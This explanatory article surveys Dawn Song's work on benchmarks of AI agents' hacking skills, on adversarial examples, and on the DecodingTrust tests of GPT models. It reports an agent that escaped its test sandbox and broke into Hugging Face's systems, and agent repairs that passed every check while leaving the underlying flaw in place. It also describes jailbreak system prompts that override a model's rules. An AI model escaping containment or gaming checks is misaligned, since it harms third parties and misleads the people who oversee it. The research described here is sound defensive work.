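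Wang and colleagues grade inputs automatically. They build each program with sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. An input counts as a success if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that it triggered the right flaw. This works well for memory errors in C and C++ programs, but not for many other weaknesses, such as a website that shows one customer's orders to another.

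The first scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. The models did about as well on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training data ended as on older ones, so they were probably not just reproducing published answers.

The agents also found flaws that nobody had reported. Some of their inputs crashed the repaired versions too, and a few still crashed the latest release. Wang and colleagues then let agents search 431 projects without any description. Altogether, the researchers confirmed 34 new vulnerabilities and reported them to the developers.

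CyberGym's main task has since become too easy to separate the best systems. The security company depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* warns that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the test more than real skill. Some of the remaining failures come from unclear descriptions or from inputs that trigger a different bug. Other tests have also become too easy. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the co-founder of a security firm whose agents beat every public benchmark of this kind within four weeks.

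### Harder tests

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests more of a security researcher's job than reproducing a known flaw. The agent receives the code without a description of the vulnerability. It must find a vulnerability, prove that it exists, and repair it without breaking the program's other functions. The test covers 920 vulnerabilities. In the results below, each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row, which had no cost limit. In the "repair only" column, the agent received a working proof of concept at the start.

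| Model | Repair only | Find, prove and repair | Repaired the known flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The agents' main difficulty was finding the flaw. Most successful agents found a different vulnerability from the one the researchers had in mind, which would still be useful to a developer. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better without the cost limit. Some agents' repairs passed every check but only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the underlying mistake in place, so a person would need to review their work.

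Song also co-authored *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test led by Stanford researchers. It uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and the rewards give a rough idea of what an agent's success is worth.

ExploitGym, which RDI researchers released in May 2026 with three other institutions, tests whether agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Causing a crash is not enough, since a crash does not by itself give an attacker control of a computer. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had begun a similar project, and the two teams began working together after a CyberGym author gave a talk there.

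In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own models, without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. While trying to solve the test, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape the restricted environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's containment was at fault, not the benchmark. But the incident shows that testing a capable enough model's attack skills can be dangerous and requires stronger isolation than an ordinary software test.

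Song is also working on ways to prevent such flaws. In 2025 she became a senior fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Her AI2050 profile describes a project to build AI tools that write code along with a mathematical proof that the code meets a security specification. Such a proof could rule out whole classes of vulnerability, but only those the specification covers.

### Evidence-based AI policy

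Song has argued that policy should rest on this sort of measurement. In her October 2024 talk *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, she counted about 120 AI bills in Congress and 600 in the states. Researchers disagreed about which risks mattered most and had recently fought over SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety rules for developers of the largest models.

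Song and other researchers proposed five priorities: understand the risks better, make developers more transparent, detect dangerous capabilities early, develop defenses, and reduce the divisions among researchers. She said that voluntary disclosure was not enough and that regulation should standardize what developers report.

Song recommends assessing a risk by asking how much AI adds to what people could already do. For hacking, this means comparing an attacker who has an AI agent with one who has only existing tools. The answer changes as models improve, so researchers have to keep repeating the analysis. CyberGym, for example, quickly went from a hard test to an easy one.

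One objection is that solid evidence of a serious danger may arrive too late to act on. Song proposes what she calls conditional responses, in which researchers and policymakers agree in advance on which findings should lead to which measures. This would save time once the evidence appeared, but the same divided community would first have to agree on the thresholds, and it would need tests that can still detect whether a model has crossed them.

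## From adversarial examples to DecodingTrust and Virtue AI

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, so that a model misjudges it. Song studied such inputs with her Berkeley group before Oasis Labs existed, and this research continued outside the company. It contributed to DecodingTrust, a broad test of OpenAI's models, published in 2023. A year later, some of the same researchers founded Virtue AI to sell security testing.

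### The attacker's problem

Suppose a classifier f labels an image x correctly, and an attacker wants it to give a different label, y*. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ (delta) that has this effect:

minimize H(x + δ, x), subject to f(x + δ) = y*

H measures the distance between the altered image and the original. A common choice for H is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The attacker aims for a specific wrong label in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one.

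The constraint is awkward to search with, because a label either changes or it doesn't, and a near miss looks the same as a complete failure. Attackers therefore usually minimize a sum instead:

λ · (size of δ) + J(f(x + δ), y*)

J shrinks as the model gets closer to answering y*, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change small. Training uses a similar search to fit a model to images, but the attack adjusts the image instead of the model. The attacker's search requires access to the model's internals, but an example built for one model sometimes fools another.

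### The stop-sign study

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial attacks on real objects in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Song and Bo Li, then both at Berkeley, were among the nine authors. A digital attack can change any pixel, but someone who tampers with a stop sign cannot control the background, and a passing camera records the sign from many distances and angles. The camera may miss very faint changes, and printers cannot reproduce every color.

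The researchers searched for a single alteration that worked on average across many pictures of the sign. Some were photographs taken under different conditions, and others were digitally cropped, brightened or distorted. The researchers confined the changes to the sign's surface, penalized unprintable colors, and shaped some of the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

They attacked two classifiers of their own. One recognized 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy, and the other, trained on German signs plus the US stop sign, reached 95.7%. In the lab, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. On the road, they drove toward it at up to 20 miles per hour while recording with a smartphone, then classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier recognized the unaltered sign and, under the same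 conditions, classified the altered one as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Road |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style lettering | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

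Each lab figure comes from only 15 photographs, and some successes were narrow. In one, the classifier gave the speed limit a 37% probability and the stop sign 31%. The researchers had also cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign in at least 90% of cases, which could be dangerous in a car.

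A self-driving car usually relies on a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene before identifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues, who had shared their data for that test, answered that they had set out to study only classifiers and had since adapted the attack to the YOLO detector. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes other attacks that worked on detectors. The original study showed that a physical attack on a classifier was practical, but not that stickers would make a car of the time drive through a stop sign.

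### Why combined defenses failed

Researchers had proposed many defenses, most of them weak, and some hoped that combining several weak ones would produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations. All five authors, including Song and Nicholas Carlini, were at Berkeley.

One combination, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colors, and a smoothed copy. If the predictions differ too much, it flags the image as suspicious. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling altered images from normal ones when attackers didn't know about the defense. Warren He and colleagues assumed that the attacker did know, and for every image they tried, they found an alteration that produced matching wrong predictions on all three versions.

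The defense did force them to make larger changes. On handwritten digits, the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 4.76. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1, and distortion grows with the square root of the number of pixels reversed, so this is like going from about 2 reversed pixels to about 23, out of 784. On small color photographs, the combination was easier to beat than color reduction alone.

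The second combination was a panel of specialist classifiers, which also failed on every image. The third joined three unrelated detectors, any of which could reject an image. Fooling all three took about 60% more distortion than fooling an unprotected classifier, but the changes were still too small for a person to notice. The detectors shared some weaknesses. Depending on the pair, between 18% and 96% of the images built to evade one also evaded another. These three failures show why a defense has to be tested against attackers who know how it works, though they don't prove that every combination will fail.

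### Who and what moved to Oasis Labs

Warren He, the first author of that study, later co-authored *Ekiden*, as did Jernej Kos. In 2017, Kos, Fischer and Song wrote *Adversarial examples for generative models*, on attacks against models that produce images rather than labels. Kos and Song also wrote a workshop paper that year on attacking models that learn to choose actions.

They do not seem to have brought the topic to the company. None of its known products is designed to detect or withstand adversarial examples, and Ekiden's enclaves address a different problem. If an applicant altered a loan application to fool Ekiden's credit-scoring contract, the enclave would keep the application secret, run the contract as written, and sign a valid attestation for the wrong score. Both lines of work assume a capable attacker who knows the system, but that assumption is normal in computer security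 and is not evidence that one grew out of the other.

### How DecodingTrust tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Li continued this work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where it expanded from altered images to the many ways a language model can go wrong. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. Its 19 authors include Li, Song and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, and none lists Oasis Labs as an affiliation.

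The team used fixed March 2023 versions of both models so that OpenAI's updates could not change the results midway. The tests contained more than half a million prompts and cost about $9,000 to run on GPT-4 and $500 on GPT-3.5. Many tests had an ordinary version and a misleading one. The misleading text was often in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

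The table shows the combined scores, out of 100, with a small version of Meta's Llama 2 for comparison. Higher is better.

| Perspective | What the tests examine | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | Abusive text | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotypes | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | Texts altered to cause mistakes | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
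| Out-of-distribution robustness | Unfamiliar styles and recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Misleading worked examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | Disclosure of personal information | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | Recognition of wrongdoing | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | Equal predictions across groups | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

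GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on only two of the eight. (The paper's text also credits it with the best result on adversarial demonstrations, but the scores put GPT-3.5 ahead.)

The test in the third row continues the earlier research on adversarial examples. On an existing set of altered texts, GPT-4 answered 78.4% correctly and GPT-3.5 67.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best earlier model. Small changes could still cause errors. Replacing "experienced" with "skilled", for example, reversed GPT-4's judgment of whether a sentence was positive or negative. The researchers then built new examples against open models and tried them on OpenAI's. GPT-4's accuracy was only 55.6% on the examples built against Alpaca, one of the open models. An attacker can therefore prepare examples on a model whose internals are public and use them against one whose internals are secret.

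### Why GPT-4 was easier to mislead

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 with ordinary instructions and worse with malicious ones. In the toxicity test, each model continued every prompt 25 times, and the researchers counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For harmless prompts with ordinary instructions, the rate was 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4, compared with 31% for the largest GPT-3 model. When the system prompt encouraged abuse and told the models to ignore OpenAI's rules, the rate rose to 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4.

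A prompt counted toward those rates if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic, so they don't mean that nearly every response was toxic. The models differed more in the severity of their worst response to each prompt, which averaged 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ethics test showed the same reversal. GPT-4 judged 96.1% of ordinary cases correctly, slightly more than GPT-3.5's 92.7%. But when given prompts designed to mislead, it accepted immoral behavior 54.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5.

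Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. This is supported by a privacy test in which they mentioned personal details in a conversation, told the models to keep them private, and then asked the models to reveal them. GPT-4 protected every type of detail, while GPT-3.5 revealed several, including phone numbers and passwords. Given three examples of an assistant revealing such details, both models leaked every type. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because no experiment varied only the ability to follow instructions and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data.

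### Back to the Enron emails

Another privacy test used the Enron emails, from which Carlini and colleagues had recovered card numbers in *The Secret Sharer*. The DecodingTrust team asked the models for the email addresses of about 3,300 people, excluding addresses at Enron. They did not know whether OpenAI had trained on the emails, but suspected it had because a widely used public collection of training text includes them.

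The results depended on what the attacker already knew. GPT-4 produced up to 48.2% of the addresses correctly when given five other people's addresses at the same domain. Without the domain, neither model reached 1%. When given instead the text that came before an address in the original email, GPT-3.5 completed up to 5.2% of addresses and GPT-4 up to 4.0%.

The 48.2% probably overstates how much GPT-4 had memorized. Many organizations build addresses from people's names, so anyone who knows the domain and a few examples can guess some of the other addresses. DecodingTrust has no test like the canary comparison in *The Secret Sharer* to separate such guesses from memorization. The 5.2% is better evidence of memorization because the researchers did not deliberately supply the domain.

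### Problems with the scores

A plain average of the eight scores would put Llama 2 first with about 75, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 72 and GPT-4 with 69. Part of Llama 2's lead comes from its perfect fairness score. That test measures whether a model makes favorable predictions equally often for different groups, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score high on fairness and still predict poorly.

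A single score can hide large differences. GPT-4's 66.1 for privacy combines 77.3 on the Enron test, 72.9 for protecting details in conversation, and 48.2 for understanding when something is confidential. The paper gives the Enron test a weight of 40% and the other two 30% each, but the published score matches equal weights, which make it about one point lower. A hospital that wants to protect patients' details in conversation should look at the 72.9 rather than the combined score.

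*Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores lose their value, argues that averaging creates more confidence than the weakest measurement justifies. Margins of error would help, but according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The scores also go out of date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which looks back on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language models, describes benchmarks such as DecodingTrust as snapshots. OpenAI has long since replaced both models tested. The DecodingTrust team expected this and released its tools so that others could test newer models.

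Publishing a test makes it easier to reuse, but its questions can then end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and a model may then do well by remembering the answers. *Position* cites an estimate that contamination makes a fixed test meaningless within 6 to 12 months. Developers could also train on the questions deliberately. Wang and colleagues planned to keep newly generated prompts private for this reason, although outsiders then cannot check whether those prompts are good.

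Others defend benchmarks but want better safeguards. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) audited several models and found widespread but uneven signs of contamination, so two models with similar scores may deserve different levels of trust. It recommends auditing the scores rather than abandoning the tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives benchmark developers a checklist that includes contamination checks, a hidden set of questions, and uncertainty estimates.

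*MMDT* (2025) extended DecodingTrust's approach to models that handle images as well as text. It found serious weaknesses from every perspective, and no model was consistently the best. Its acknowledgments list Virtue AI among the funders, so a company that sells safety testing helped pay for research that showed a need for such testing. This is a reason to want independent replication, though it does not make the findings wrong.

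By 2026, much of the testing had moved to agents, as in RDI's security benchmarks. Song had also become critical of benchmarks in general. Hale (2026) reports in *'The goal is not to replace humans'* that Song considers many of them irrelevant at a time when companies are struggling to show a return on AI.

### Virtue AI

Song, Li, Koyejo and a fourth researcher founded Virtue AI in 2024. The company had much closer ties to DecodingTrust than Oasis Labs had to the work on adversarial examples. Three of its four founders had written the benchmark, and the company also looked for weaknesses in AI systems. It is unclear whether Virtue AI's products reused any of the benchmark's code or prompts.

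*Fortinet 併購 Virtue AI 強化企業 AI 應用運行安全* (何, 2026) describes four Virtue AI products. VirtueRed attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and VirtueGuard is meant to stop it from producing sensitive or inappropriate output. AgentSuite-Red places an agent in a simulated workplace, with imitations of more than 50 applications, and tests how it behaves under attack. AgentSuite-Blue checks whether an agent keeps to a company's rules and contacts unauthorized services. The agent products go beyond DecodingTrust, which tested what models wrote rather than what they did. According to Gold, Virtue AI had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US standards agency NIST.

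Meta hired Song, Li, Koyejo and other members of the team in June 2026 but did not buy the company. Axios reported that Song and Li would report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental AI research lab. Meta had already worked with Song on the 2022 fairness test with Oasis Labs, but nothing suggests that project led to the hires.

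On August 18, the cybersecurity company Fortinet announced that it had bought Virtue AI. Most of the startup's roughly 30 employees had already gone to Meta, so Fortinet mainly acquired the technology and, according to 何, the chief executive. It planned to add the technology to FortiAIGate, a product that monitors how a company's employees and agents use AI. Tarre (2026), in *Fortinet buys Virtue AI to bolster AI security tools*, reports that Fortinet did not disclose the price and called it immaterial to its business.

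On October 2, a Meta spokesperson told Gold that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI because things "didn't work out as planned", and blamed clashing work styles. Song was one of those hires, so she has probably left Meta too, but neither she nor Meta is known to have confirmed it. Her position since then is undocumented.
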